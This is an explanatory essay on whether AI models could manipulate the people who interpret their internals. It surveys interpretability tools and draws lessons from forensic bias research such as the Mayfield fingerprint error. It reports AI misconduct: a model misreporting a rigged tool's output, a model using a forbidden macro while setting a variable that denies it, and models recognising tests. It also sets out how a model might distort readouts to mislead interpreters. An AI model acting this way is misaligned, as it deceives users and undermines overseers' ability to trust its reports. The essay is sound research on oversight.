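# Can an AI system manipulate the humans who interpret its internals?

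## What does a human see when interpreting a model's internals?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between the text that goes in and the text that comes out. Engineers who build a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, decide how it learns but not what it learns, so they have to study the trained model to find out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers began by inspecting individual units by hand. Between about 2016 and 2019, many of them trained small classifiers on networks' internal states, and by mid-2024 they could extract interpretable components from models with billions of parameters. Developers now use such methods before releasing a model. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 uses them to assess whether the model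 deceives people or sabotages work.

The person who does this work, the interpreter, sees readouts of the network rather than the network itself. These readouts are scores, word lists or descriptions that software computes from the network's internal numbers. The network under study, the target model, produces those numbers and often much of the text as well. Whether it could use this to mislead the interpreter depends on the steps between the model and a written finding, and on who controls each step.

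### From a transcript to a readout

One case from the Opus 4.6 assessment includes all the steps. An automated audit had found a pattern of the model misreporting what a software tool had returned. In the example that Anthropic's researchers studied, the model was given an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) revisits the case and adds that the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, yet told the model to report results accurately.

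The researchers had shaped the evidence before anyone looked inside the model, by rigging the tool, picking the transcript and picking which of its words to examine. The target model had shaped it too, by writing the reply. The choice of words matters because the most expressive tools are too slow to run on everything. In a simulated blackmail test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled fifty points from each long response, and their tool detected the model's suspicion that it was being tested less often than the model stated that suspicion outright. The sample had mostly missed the passages where the model stated it.

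A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. Only the target model computes the activation, but the researcher chooses which layer to examine. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also examined a model with an implanted aim of exploiting known biases in the system that graded its answers. A tool trained on activations from just before the model's midpoint revealed that aim. Tools trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model revealed individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

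Raw activations mean nothing to a human reader, and researchers have several ways of turning them into readouts.

A **probe** is a small classifier trained to detect one concept in a model's activations. The simplest probes multiply each number in the activation by a weight and add up the results. The researcher picks the concept and the training examples. If someone had trained a deception probe for this case, it would have given the token "491" a single score. A high score shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

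A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) needs no concept in advance. It rewrites an activation x as a much longer list f in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and training balances accurate rebuilding against the number of active entries. Each entry of f is a **feature**. Typically fewer than 1% of features are active on any one input (Kim, Lee and colleagues, *DECODE*, 2026). In the 491 case, Anthropic's researchers found features related to bugs and deception early on, which led them to ask whether the model intended to deceive.

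The **Jacobian lens**, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, produces a ranked list of words that an activation disposes the model to say, now or later. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in an activation would alter the model's final layer, at the same token and at later ones. They average the resulting matrix of derivatives (the Jacobian) over a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by this average and applying the model's output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider", a word found in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider component of the activation with an ant component, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6, so the lens had picked out something the model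 was using. They also applied the lens to an Opus 4.6 transcript in which the model silently replaced a tool's wrong value with the right one. "Hiding" appeared at the tool call and "secret" just after the wrong value came back.

An **activation verbalizer** is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in prose. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is a verbalizer trained together with a second model that rebuilds the activation from the description. For the token after "491", the verbalizer in Anthropic's assessment wrote "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." Verbalizers can express far more than a word list, but they also confabulate, making fluent claims that are false or that the activation does not support.

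The makers of each tool limit what it can reveal. The Jacobian lens can only name concepts that have a single-token name, so "prompt injection" comes out as two separate words that the reader must join. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained their verbalizer on summaries written by another Claude model. They say the prompt for those summaries "deliberately leads the witness", and they accept that this introduced unknown biases.

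### From a readout to a finding

A verbalizer's output is in words, but an SAE feature is only a position in a list and needs a label. A typical SAE has 16,384 to 262,144 features, so the labels usually come from another language model, which reads the passages that activate each feature most strongly. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for such work, warns that the labels depend heavily on the prompt and can be too general to tell concepts apart or too specific to be useful. When a concept makes no sense, the fault may lie with the target model, the set of features or the label, and there is no established way to tell which.

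An accurate label can still mislead. An expert working with Kim and colleagues found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label described its feature fairly, and the expert saw the problem only after reading the two side by side. If a feature labelled "deception" had a similar gap, an interpreter watching only that feature could wrongly conclude from its inactivity that the model was being honest.

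*CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for drawing graphs of how features influence one another, displays the top tokens for each feature alongside sample passages and automatic labels. Users can also group features into clusters and draw the connections between them, so interpreters create part of what they see. The public display for the 491 case consists of a few chosen features, a simplified diagram and curated excerpts of verbalizer output.

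Someone then has to judge what the features mean. The early features suggested an intent to deceive, but Anthropic's researchers then computed an attribution graph, which estimates how features caused a particular output, and it suggested a different explanation. The model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that result outweighed the tool's 492 when it wrote its reply. The deception features became active only on tokens after the model had given the corrected answer. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced lines such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" They concluded that the substitution was not deliberate deception and that the model registered it as misleading only afterwards. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpreted the case the same way, because their verbalizer's output mentioned deception at the misreported answer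 and not before it.

This seems the best reading of the evidence, but an interpreter who had stopped at the feature labels would have reached a different one. The order in which an interpreter reads the evidence may also matter. Kim and colleagues had three experts diagnose the features of one SAE, and one of them habitually read the machine-generated explanations before the example passages. For one feature, this expert read the explanation "missing", found few matches in the passages and marked the explanation as faulty, although the pattern was there in phrases such as "citation omitted". The expert later reversed that judgement and two others like it. The two experts who started with the passages showed no such effect. With three people and no controlled comparison, this is suggestive at most.

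More readouts do not necessarily help. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants who saw three explanations of a model at once tended to treat apparent agreement as confirmation and to disregard what did not fit. A reader could easily make the same mistake with the 491 case. The features, the verbalizer and the simulated user all suggest that the model registered a falsehood, but all three draw on the same model's computations, so their agreement should count for less than agreement between independent sources.

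The last step is the report. The case fills a few of the system card's more than two hundred pages, and most readers will see only those pages. In them, the researchers write that they have no evidence of the behaviour spreading to other forms of deception. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* later describes a test of AI auditing agents on six transcripts, including the 491 case, that uses the conclusions of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues as the answer key. The paper acknowledges that this ground truth rests on a potentially unreliable tool. If the original interpretation contains a mistake, a later tool that repeats it would be scored as correct.

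### Accident, training and intent

Evidence about a model's internals can mislead by accident. The word "hiding" appeared in a readout before the tool had returned anything wrong. The researchers attribute it to the system prompt, which framed tool calls as private. If they are right, the word reflects those instructions rather than an attempt to mislead, though a reader could mistake it for a confession. Running the same transcript without the privacy wording would test this fairly directly.

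Training can also make a model's readouts more reassuring without changing its behaviour. This may happen when a developer keeps adjusting the model until the readouts look good, even if the model knows nothing about interpreters. An experiment in the Jacobian lens paper shows how easily training changes what an interpreter sees. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to voice ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Afterwards, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more prominent in the lens even during uninterrupted tasks.

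Here the new words reflected components that affected the model's behavior. On a test of whether the model admits to a fabricated software bug, training cut its dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the components behind the ethics-related words raised the score back to 0.22, while the same removal left the untrained model at 0.25. On a second test, of role-play with hidden deceptive instructions, training cut the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05 and removal raised it only to 0.23, so the visible words accounted for at most part of the improvement. An interpreter using only the lens could not have told whether the components behind the words affected the model's behavior at all.

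Manipulation is narrower than either of these. A target model manipulates its interpreter when it changes what the interpreter sees in order to bring about a false conclusion. A misleading readout is therefore not enough to establish it, and neither is a readout full of words about deception. The evidence would have to connect the distortion to the interpreter:

- The model represents that someone is reading its internals, or will act on what they find.
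- The distortion appears when the model has grounds to expect such a reader and fades when it does not, with the task held constant.
- The distortion changes with what the reader would conclude, for instance when a different false conclusion would serve the model's aim.
- Removing the model's representation of the reader, by an intervention like the exchange of spider for ant, removes the distortion.

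An accident should show none of these dependencies. An effect of training should appear when researchers compare the model before and after that training, and should persist whether or not the model expects a reader. Training can also teach a model to respond to cues of being observed without representing an observer or a purpose. This case is hard to classify because the model would pass the second test and might look like a manipulator. Only the third and fourth tests could distinguish it from one, and both are difficult to run.

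The 491 case is not manipulation of an interpreter by this standard. If the model misled anyone, it misled the user, and even that has an innocent explanation, based on the attribution graph. A case from Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, is somewhat closer to it. The model used a macro after being told not to, and set a variable declaring that it had used none. The verbalizer's text described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. But the variable was in the model's output rather than its internals, and the evidence for the motive is itself a verbalizer's description.

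### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

To say how far something has misled an interpreter, it helps to separate how well the evidence distinguishes two possibilities from how much evidence the interpreter demands. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics and psychology, gives each a number. **Sensitivity**, written d′, is the distance between the average score when the thing sought is present and the average score when it is absent, measured in standard deviations:

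d′ = (μ_present − μ_absent) / σ

A d′ of 0 means that the scores carry no information. The **decision threshold** is the score above which the interpreter answers "yes". Nobody can observe the scores underlying human judgements, so researchers estimate d′ as z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations. The hit rate is how often the interpreter answers "yes" when the correct answer is "yes", and the false-alarm rate is how often they answer "yes" when it is "no".

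The Jacobian lens paper, for example, scores points in audit transcripts by how strongly the lens favours "fictional" and "simulation" over a hundred unrelated words, using this as a sign that the model has recognised a test. It compares the scores with the results of an NLA-based detector, which flagged 198 of roughly 94,000 points. A randomly chosen flagged point had a higher lens score than a randomly chosen unflagged one 85.3% of the time. If both sets of scores follow normal curves of equal width, that corresponds to a d′ of about 1.5.

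A threshold halfway between the two averages would then catch about 153 of the 198 flagged points but also produce about 21,000 false alarms. Moving the threshold to two standard deviations above the unflagged average would cut the false alarms to about 2,100 but catch only 61 of the flagged points. The sensitivity, meaning the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, is the same in both cases. These figures treat the NLA-based detector as correct, so strictly they measure agreement between two tools.

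A model could in principle manipulate an interpreter by changing either d′ or the amount of evidence the interpreter demands before raising an alarm. If the model's activations looked alike whether or not it was deceiving, d′ would fall, and the interpreter could not recover the lost information by being more careful. If the model told the interpreter a reassuring story, the interpreter might demand more evidence even though d′ stayed the same. Better instruments would address the first problem, and changes to how people work would address the second.

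### Why compare interpretability with forensic science?

Forensic examiners face a similar problem. A fingerprint examiner has to decide whether a smudged mark from a crime scene matches a suspect's clean print. The patterns are often ambiguous, and the examiner sees them through enhanced images and ranked lists from a database search. The conclusion can send someone to prison, yet in ordinary casework the examiner may never learn whether it was right. For two decades researchers have measured contextual bias in examiners, which is the effect of irrelevant information on their judgement, and have tested procedures to limit it. No published study appears to have tried those procedures on interpretability work, so any case for adopting them rests on inference, although Kim and colleagues independently made a related recommendation to show interpreters the evidence before the explanations. The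 comparison is weakest for manipulation, because a target model, unlike a fingerprint, might change depending on who is going to examine it.

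## How does the presentation of evidence sway forensic examiners?

Forensic examiners compare fingerprints, shoeprints and similar patterns largely by eye. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* (Thompson, 2023) points out that examiners generally record no measurements and have no objective rule for how much similarity is enough. Fingerprint examiners follow a procedure called ACE-V (analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification), but it only sets out the steps of an examination, and each examiner decides how much similarity to require.

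Examiners have tended not to see this as a weakness. In *Cognitive Bias and Blindness*, Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2017) surveyed 403 experienced examiners in 21 countries and found that they generally considered their judgements nearly infallible.

### The Mayfield error

On 11 March 2004, terrorists bombed several commuter trains in Madrid, killing about 200 people. The Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and asked the FBI, through Interpol, to help identify them. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, reports that an FBI computer searched millions of stored prints and returned 20 candidates. An examiner matched one of the fingerprints on the bag to the fourth candidate and, following the laboratory's usual practice, did not compare the rest. A second examiner verified the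 match, and a unit chief agreed.

The print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The FBI put him under 24-hour surveillance and arrested him on 6 May. On 19 May the Spanish police told the FBI that the mark had come from an Algerian national, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield was released the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification and apologised.

The two men's prints were alike to an extremely rare degree. As many as ten points on the mark from the bag matched points on Mayfield's print in position, orientation and the number of ridges between them. The similarity also misled a fourth examiner, whom the court had appointed. But the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General concluded that the FBI examiners could have avoided the error, and that circular reasoning was one of its causes. The mark was murky in places, while Mayfield's print on file was clear. Details in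 the clear print led the examiners to see features in the murky one that were not there. Where the two plainly differed, they accepted, on too little evidence, the explanation that the finger had touched the bag twice.

Investigators can rarely check this kind of reasoning, but here they had the prints of the true source, Daoud. The Inspector General compared the features that the FBI had used to identify Mayfield with those it later used to identify Daoud. Some of the features in the Mayfield identification had no counterpart in Daoud's prints. The Inspector General also compared the points as first coded for the computer search with the FBI's revised interpretation of them after examiners had seen Mayfield's print. Seeing his print had changed how they interpreted the crime-scene print.

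Prejudice explains at most part of the error. People often cite the case as an example of prejudice because Mayfield was a Muslim who had once represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. But the Inspector General found that when the first examiner declared the match, he knew only an FBI identification number and which finger the print came from. The laboratory learned about Mayfield's religion and clients later. In mid-April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative, and the FBI examiners said they were "absolutely confident" before they had found out why the Spanish disagreed. The Inspector General thought the information about Mayfield had probably contributed to this failure to reconsider, but put more weight on the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's confidence in its own staff.

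The original error therefore came from something the examiners needed to see. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) lists such reference material as a source of bias separate from irrelevant facts about the case. A laboratory can withhold a suspect's confession from an examiner, but it has to show the suspect's fingerprint and can only control when. The labels and descriptions that interpretability tools produce may cause a similar bias. A verbalizer's sentence is clearer than the activation behind it, so an interpreter who reads the sentence first may find support for it in ambiguous evidence. This is an inference from the fingerprint case.

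### Experiments on irrelevant information

Experiments on contextual bias need a definition of "irrelevant", and Thompson gives a precise one, following the US National Commission on Forensic Science. Let E be what the examiner observes in the two patterns, H the proposition that they share a source, and A the proposition that they do not. A piece of context C is irrelevant to the task if it leaves both of these probabilities unchanged:

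p(E | H, C) = p(E | H) and p(E | A, C) = p(E | A)

By this definition, the fact that a fingerprint came from a curved surface is relevant, because curvature changes how a true match would look. A confession is irrelevant because, although it makes H more probable, it doesn't change how alike two prints from the same finger look. Examiners regularly receive irrelevant information of this kind. Dror reports that fingerprint examiners learn about the suspect's criminal history more than 40% of the time.

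The best-known experiments tested examiners against their own past decisions. In one, Dror and colleagues showed each of five examiners a pair of fingerprints that the examiner had matched years earlier in a real case, but said it was the FBI's mistaken match from the Madrid bombing. Four of the five no longer called it a match. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) cite this in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* as evidence that knowing about an erroneous earlier match can push examiners away from their own conclusions. However, this was an extreme test, because the researchers told examiners that other experts had already got these prints wrong.

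Dror and Charlton (2006) gave examiners prints they had judged before, with a more ordinary story suggesting that the suspect either had confessed or had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) and many others repeat this figure, which rests on six examiners and four changed judgements out of 24 comparisons with a biasing story.

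A sample that mixes several people's DNA can be hard to interpret, despite DNA analysis's reputation for objectivity. Dror and Hampikian (2011) took such a mixture from a real rape case in which one suspect had accepted a plea bargain and testified against the others. The original analysts knew this and concluded that they could not exclude one of the other suspects as a contributor. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. Twelve excluded the suspect, four called the data inconclusive and only one agreed with the original conclusion. The study did not assign analysts at random to hear about the plea bargain, so the original analysts may have differed from the 17 in other ways. The 17 also disagreed with one another.

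Outside forensic laboratories, researchers have found large effects on simple visual judgements. In one experiment that Stewart and Kukucka describe, people judged how alike an adult and a child looked. Telling them that the two were related affected their ratings more than whether the two really were.

Cooper and Meterko, of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, reviewed the forensic research in 2019. According to a summary from CSAFE, a US centre for forensic statistics, they covered 29 studies in 14 disciplines. One study asked whether the clothes found with a skeleton affected anthropologists' judgement of its sex. Among studies of working examiners or trainees, information about the suspect or crime influenced conclusions in nine of the 11 that tested this. Knowledge of an earlier decision influenced conclusions in all four studies that examined it, as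 did the way examiners received the known sample for comparison.

Those counts make it hard to believe that examiners are immune. They are a much weaker guide to the size of the effects, because a study counts the same whether its effect is tiny or huge, and journals may be less likely to publish studies that find nothing. The evidence is also thin outside fingerprints, which account for 11 of the studies, while no other discipline has more than three.

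### How often do examiners contradict themselves anyway?

An examiner who changes a decision after hearing about a confession might have changed it anyway. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) measured how often examiners change their decisions without such information. They retested 72 examiners about seven months after an initial test, giving each one 25 pairs of prints from that test. The examiners weren't told that they had seen the prints before, and they heard no story about a suspect.

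The examiners repeated 89% of their correct matches and about 90% of their correct exclusions. Most of the changes were to "inconclusive" rather than to the opposite answer. Of 265 correct matches, 20 became inconclusive or a similar non-answer and nine became exclusions. The examiners repeated 92% of the matches they had rated medium or easier, but only 69% of those they had rated difficult. Different examiners agreed with each other even less often. When one declared a match on a difficult pair, another reached the same decision only 55% of the time.

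This baseline makes Dror and Charlton's result look weaker. If each of the 24 judgements had a 10% chance of changing without any story, four or more would change about 21% of the time, and more often if the prints were difficult. Random inconsistency would not explain examiners consistently moving towards the answer the story implied, but four changes are too few to establish that pattern.

The same caution applies to Dror and Hampikian's result. The original analysts and the 17 others may have disagreed partly because the evidence was hard to interpret.

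An experiment on interpreters would also need a baseline for how often experts reverse their judgements when the order of the evidence stays the same. Without one, researchers can't tell whether the order led the expert in the study by Kim and colleagues to reverse three judgements about features.

### When a machine selects the evidence

In the experiments described so far, people supplied the irrelevant information. The closest parallel to interpretability is evidence selected and ranked by a machine. A fingerprint search system compares a mark with a database and returns a list of candidates, usually with the most similar at the top and a score beside each. An examiner then decides whether any of them matches. Automation bias here means giving the machine's ranking or score more weight than it deserves.

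During normal casework, Dror and colleagues (2012) gave 23 fingerprint examiners 3,680 candidate lists, containing 55,200 comparisons, and varied where the true match appeared on each list. According to Stewart and Kukucka, examiners spent more time on the print at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. They made false matches at the top even when the right print was further down the list. Their chance of missing a true match also depended on its position.

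This is stronger evidence than the studies of changed decisions because it covers many more comparisons by working examiners, and the researchers controlled the order of the candidates. The habit behind the errors is understandable. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, observe that if 95% of an accurate system's hits are in first place, examiners may pay less attention to lower candidates or skip them. This would usually save time and do little harm, but when the system is wrong, examiners may miss the errors they are supposed to catch.

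A ranking also differs from a confession because the computer calculates it from the prints themselves, so it carries information about how similar they are. But if the examiner relies on it, the computer's ranking and the examiner's judgment are no longer two independent checks. A court that hears that a computer found the suspect and an expert confirmed the match will probably give the combination too much weight.

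A database search can mislead even an unbiased examiner, because a search through more prints is more likely to find an innocent person whose print looks very similar, which examiners call a close non-match. When Ulery and colleagues chose the prints for their tests, the FBI's database covered about 580 million fingers. If one unrelated finger in 100 million were similar enough to a typical mark to fool an examiner, a database of that size would hold about six such fingers. The Inspector General did not think excessive faith in the search technology had contributed to the Mayfield error. But the search picked Mayfield out of millions of people because the prints were so alike, so that similarity should have counted for less than if detectives had found him by other means.

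The same arithmetic should apply to interpretability, although this is an inference. A researcher who searches 262,144 features for the one that best tracks a model's deception in a few transcripts will probably find one that fits well by chance. The match looks more impressive to a reader who sees only that feature.

Stewart and Kukucka tested contextual and automation bias with face recognition, which works much like a fingerprint search. They recruited 149 members of the public to act as examiners. For each of two crimes, participants saw a surveillance image of the perpetrator and three candidates that a face recognition program had supposedly found. All three were presumably innocent people who looked somewhat like the perpetrator. Participants rated how similar each candidate looked on a scale from 1 to 7, then chose one as the perpetrator or answered "none of them".

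In one task, researchers randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 to the candidate faces. Participants rated the faces' similarity at 4.21, 3.58 and 3.20 on average, respectively. But the scores made no difference to whom they accused. Of the 110 people who chose a candidate, almost exactly a third chose the face with each score.

In the other task, the candidates came with biographical details. One had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison when the crime took place and one had served in the US Coast Guard. These details had a small effect on similarity ratings (3.53 for the candidate with convictions and 3.14 for the veteran). But of the 84 people who accused someone, 51% chose the candidate with convictions, 26% the one who had been in prison and 23% the veteran. The people who chose the man in prison, who could not have been at the scene, may have noticed the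 word "prison" but not the dates.

The experiment doesn't show why the scores changed only the ratings while the biographies mainly changed the accusations. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that stories may be more persuasive than numbers. They also note that all the faces in the biography task were Black and all those in the score task were White, while most participants were White. People find faces of other races harder to tell apart, and harder judgements are easier to bias. Participants also paid poor attention, as only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two mistakes on six simple questions about what they had seen. If stories are more persuasive, verbalizers might sway interpreters more than probes do, because they give an account of what the model was thinking instead of a number.

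Telling people to ignore an algorithm's answers does not seem to stop the answers from influencing them. Curley and colleagues cite an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which participants compared pairs of faces shown with invented answers attributed to a face recognition algorithm. The researchers asked the participants to disregard these answers, but the answers still influenced them.

### What a small shift in the threshold costs

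An examiner who hears that a suspect has confessed may accept less similarity before declaring a match, without seeing the prints any differently. In signal detection theory, this would be a lower decision threshold with unchanged sensitivity (d′), which makes false matches more likely.

Suppose that d′ is 3, so pairs of prints from the same finger look on average three standard deviations more alike than pairs from different fingers, and that the examiner sets the threshold so that only 1% of different-finger pairs pass it. On a normal curve, that threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the different-finger average, or 0.67 below the same-finger average, so about 75% of same-finger pairs pass it. A reported match is therefore 75 times as likely when the prints come from the same finger as when they come from different fingers. This ratio is called the likelihood ratio, and it measures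 how strongly the report supports a same-finger conclusion.

If the examiner lowers the threshold by half a standard deviation, the share of matching pairs declared a match rises to 88%, but the share of non-matching pairs declared a match also rises, to 3.4%. The likelihood ratio falls from 75 to about 26, so a declared match loses about two-thirds of its value as evidence. The written report would be the same with either threshold.

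The proportion of reported matches that are wrong depends on how many of the pairs share a source. If one in ten does, about one reported match in nine is wrong at the original threshold, and about one in four at the lower threshold.

Thompson did a similar calculation with real data, fitting a model to the results of an earlier accuracy test by Ulery and colleagues. In that test, the examiners' threshold for declaring a match was 2.97 standard deviations above the different-finger average, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 500. Lowering the threshold by about a quarter of a standard deviation cuts the ratio to about 250, and each further quarter roughly halves it again. At a threshold of 2, the ratio is about 39. The figures depend on the model, but the ratio falls whenever someone lowers a threshold between two overlapping normal curves.

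Circular reasoning of the kind in the Mayfield case, where the examiners saw a stronger resemblance than existed, is probably worse than accepting a weaker resemblance. If comparing a murky mark with a clear print makes every pair look more alike by the same amount, the effect is identical to lowering the threshold. But same-finger pairs have real similarities to find, so the imagined ones may mostly make different-finger pairs look more alike. In that case d′ falls, and the examiner makes more false matches without gaining any true ones.

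| Situation | True match rate | False match rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold, d′ = 3 | 75% | 1% | 75 |
| Threshold half a standard deviation lower | 88% | 3.4% | 26 |
| Same threshold, but different-finger pairs look half a standard deviation more alike | 75% | 3.4% | 22 |

Some European laboratories avoid thresholds by having examiners report the likelihood ratio, or a phrase such as "moderate support" that stands for a range of values. Thompson thinks this could reduce contextual bias but warns that a confession might push up the examiner's estimate of the ratio. The same would apply to interpreters who report how strongly the evidence suggests deception instead of answering yes or no.

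### How large are the effects?

Some experiments have found no effect on examiners' conclusions. Hall and Player (2008) gave 70 fingerprint experts the same poor-quality mark with a report that described either a forgery or a murder. Experts who read about the murder were more likely to feel that the report had affected their analysis, but the two groups reached similar conclusions. In studies of shoeprints (2007) and bullets (2010), Kerstholt and colleagues gave Dutch examiners information that suggested a particular answer. Neither study found that it changed the examiners' judgements.

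These results deserve more attention than they usually get, though they do not refute the others. Knowing that a crime was a murder may upset an examiner, but unlike a confession, it does not suggest that this suspect did it. Kerstholt and colleagues did use suggestive information, but they tested only small groups of examiners. If a biasing story doubled the rate at which examiners change their minds, from 10% to 20%, an experiment would need about 200 independent judgements with the story and another 200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Dror and Charlton's study was too small by that standard to establish an effect, and a similarly small study that finds no effect cannot rule one out.

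The effects also seem strongest in ambiguous cases. Stewart and Kukucka cite studies in which irrelevant information had more influence on difficult fingerprints than on easier ones, on distorted or incomplete bitemarks than on clear ones, and on inconclusive lie-detector charts than on conclusive ones. Similarly, Ulery and colleagues found that even without a biasing story, examiners mostly changed their minds about prints on which they also disagreed with each other. A misleading story will probably not change an examiner's conclusion about a clear match. The risk is highest when the evidence is close to the decision threshold, because a small influence is then enough to change the conclusion.

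How much this matters in practice depends on how many cases are near the threshold, and on whether examiners behave in casework as they do in experiments. Thompson acknowledges that little is known about how examiners set their thresholds in real cases. Tests could make examiners look better than they are, because no detective is waiting for an answer, but could also make bias look more common than it is, because researchers deliberately choose difficult material.

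Expertise may not protect examiners much from bias. According to Stewart and Kukucka, only one study has directly compared experts and novices, and it found that biasing information affected experienced crime scene investigators and undergraduates equally. Curley and colleagues found that being better at recognising faces did not protect participants from a misleading hint, although only one of their 195 participants was good enough to qualify as a super-recogniser. There is some evidence that expertise helps, as professional face examiners tend to make more cautious decisions than novices.

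The experiments give good reason to believe that irrelevant information and machine rankings sway examiners when the evidence is ambiguous. They do not support any single figure for how often this happens, especially not 17%. The effects are concentrated in ambiguous cases, but that is not very reassuring for interpretability, because features with vague labels and descriptions that may be confabulated are more like an unclear fingerprint than a clear one.

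### Can irrelevant information make examiners more accurate?

Some critics accept that context sways examiners but deny that this is necessarily bad. In a 2020 review that Thompson quotes, Curley and colleagues argued that relying on irrelevant context "may even promote accurate decision-making". Most people who confess are presumably guilty, so an examiner who takes a confession into account will often lean toward the correct conclusion.

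Curley and colleagues later found some support for this in a 2025 experiment. In it, 195 members of the public watched short videos imitating security camera footage and then judged whether a face belonged to the person they had seen. Before some judgements, they read a statement that the face did or did not match. When the face matched and the statement said so, participants were more accurate, more confident and faster. But this only shows that people do better when told the right answer, and whether hints help overall depends on how often they are right.

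The threshold example shows that the critics have a point. Suppose a confession makes the odds two to one that the suspect left the print. At the original threshold, the examiner misses 25% of true matches and wrongly declares a match for 1% of non-matching prints. If a missed match counts as an error, about 17% of such cases end in one. The lower threshold reduces this to about 9%, so an examiner who wants to be right as often as possible should use it.

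But the court will hear about the confession too. Jurors who start from odds of two to one and believe that a match multiplies the odds by 75 will arrive at 150 to one. If the examiner lowered the threshold because of the confession, the match should multiply the odds by only 26, giving 52 to one. The jurors have unknowingly counted the confession twice. Thompson calls this the criminalist's paradox, because the examiner can become more accurate while making the legal system as a whole less accurate.

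Thompson built a simple model of a court that hears from one eyewitness and one fingerprint examiner. When the examiner's threshold for identifying a suspect drops from 3 to 2.5 standard deviations, with a matching drop in the threshold for excluding one, the share of guilty suspects convicted rises from 62% to 70%. The share of innocent suspects convicted more than doubles, from 1.6% to 3.5%.

The model also scores outcomes, counting a wrongful conviction as ten times worse than a wrongful acquittal. If only 10% of suspects are guilty, the score falls from 85 to 15 as the threshold drops from its highest setting to its lowest. If 90% are guilty, it rises from 15 to 49. So a lower threshold can produce better outcomes overall when nearly all suspects are guilty, although each innocent suspect faces a much higher risk of wrongful conviction. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright,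 Baltimore and colleagues, 2023) presents Thompson's analysis as correcting an error in forensic thinking, but these figures partly support the critics.

Thompson's remaining objections are practical and legal. Examiners learn about the other evidence mainly from police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or one-sided, so they are poorly placed to judge the strength of the case. Weighing the whole case is also the court's job. An examiner who does adjust the threshold should at least say so in the report. Stewart and Kukucka go further and call the accuracy argument "dangerously misguided", because a correct answer that comes from the case file adds nothing to what the court already knows.

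This last argument seems the most important for interpretability. Developers look inside a model partly because they cannot rely on what it says it is doing. If a reassuring explanation from the model leads an interpreter to set a higher threshold for a probe, a negative result depends partly on that explanation. Anyone who later treats the explanation and the probe result as separate reasons to trust the model counts the explanation twice. This could happen even if the explanation is honest.

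## Are people and AI agents swayed by explanations of a model?

Someone judging an AI model often has only an explanation of it. If that explanation is misleading, they may have little to check it against, unlike a forensic examiner who hears about a confession but can still look at the fingerprints. Most experiments on how explanations sway people have used models simpler than chatbots and participants who do not study neural networks.

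### The bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, built a deliberately unacceptable model to predict whether a defendant released on bail would flee or commit another crime. It used race and gender but ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates, which participants had picked in a survey as the most relevant facts.

The participants were all law students, and about two-thirds claimed only some familiarity with bail decisions, though the paper calls them domain experts. In the main experiment, 41 students each saw either the model's actual rules or one of three simplified explanations, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

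| What the students saw | Match with the model's predictions | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules, including race and gender | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of those four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

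Students who saw the last explanation were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model as those who saw its actual rules. That ratio is fragile because each group had only about ten people. Only one of the eleven students who saw the rules trusted the model (9.1%), and if one more had, the ratio would have been about five. Still, the gap is too wide to be explained by chance. The students' reasons depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared, even though the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

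### How can an explanation match every prediction and still mislead?

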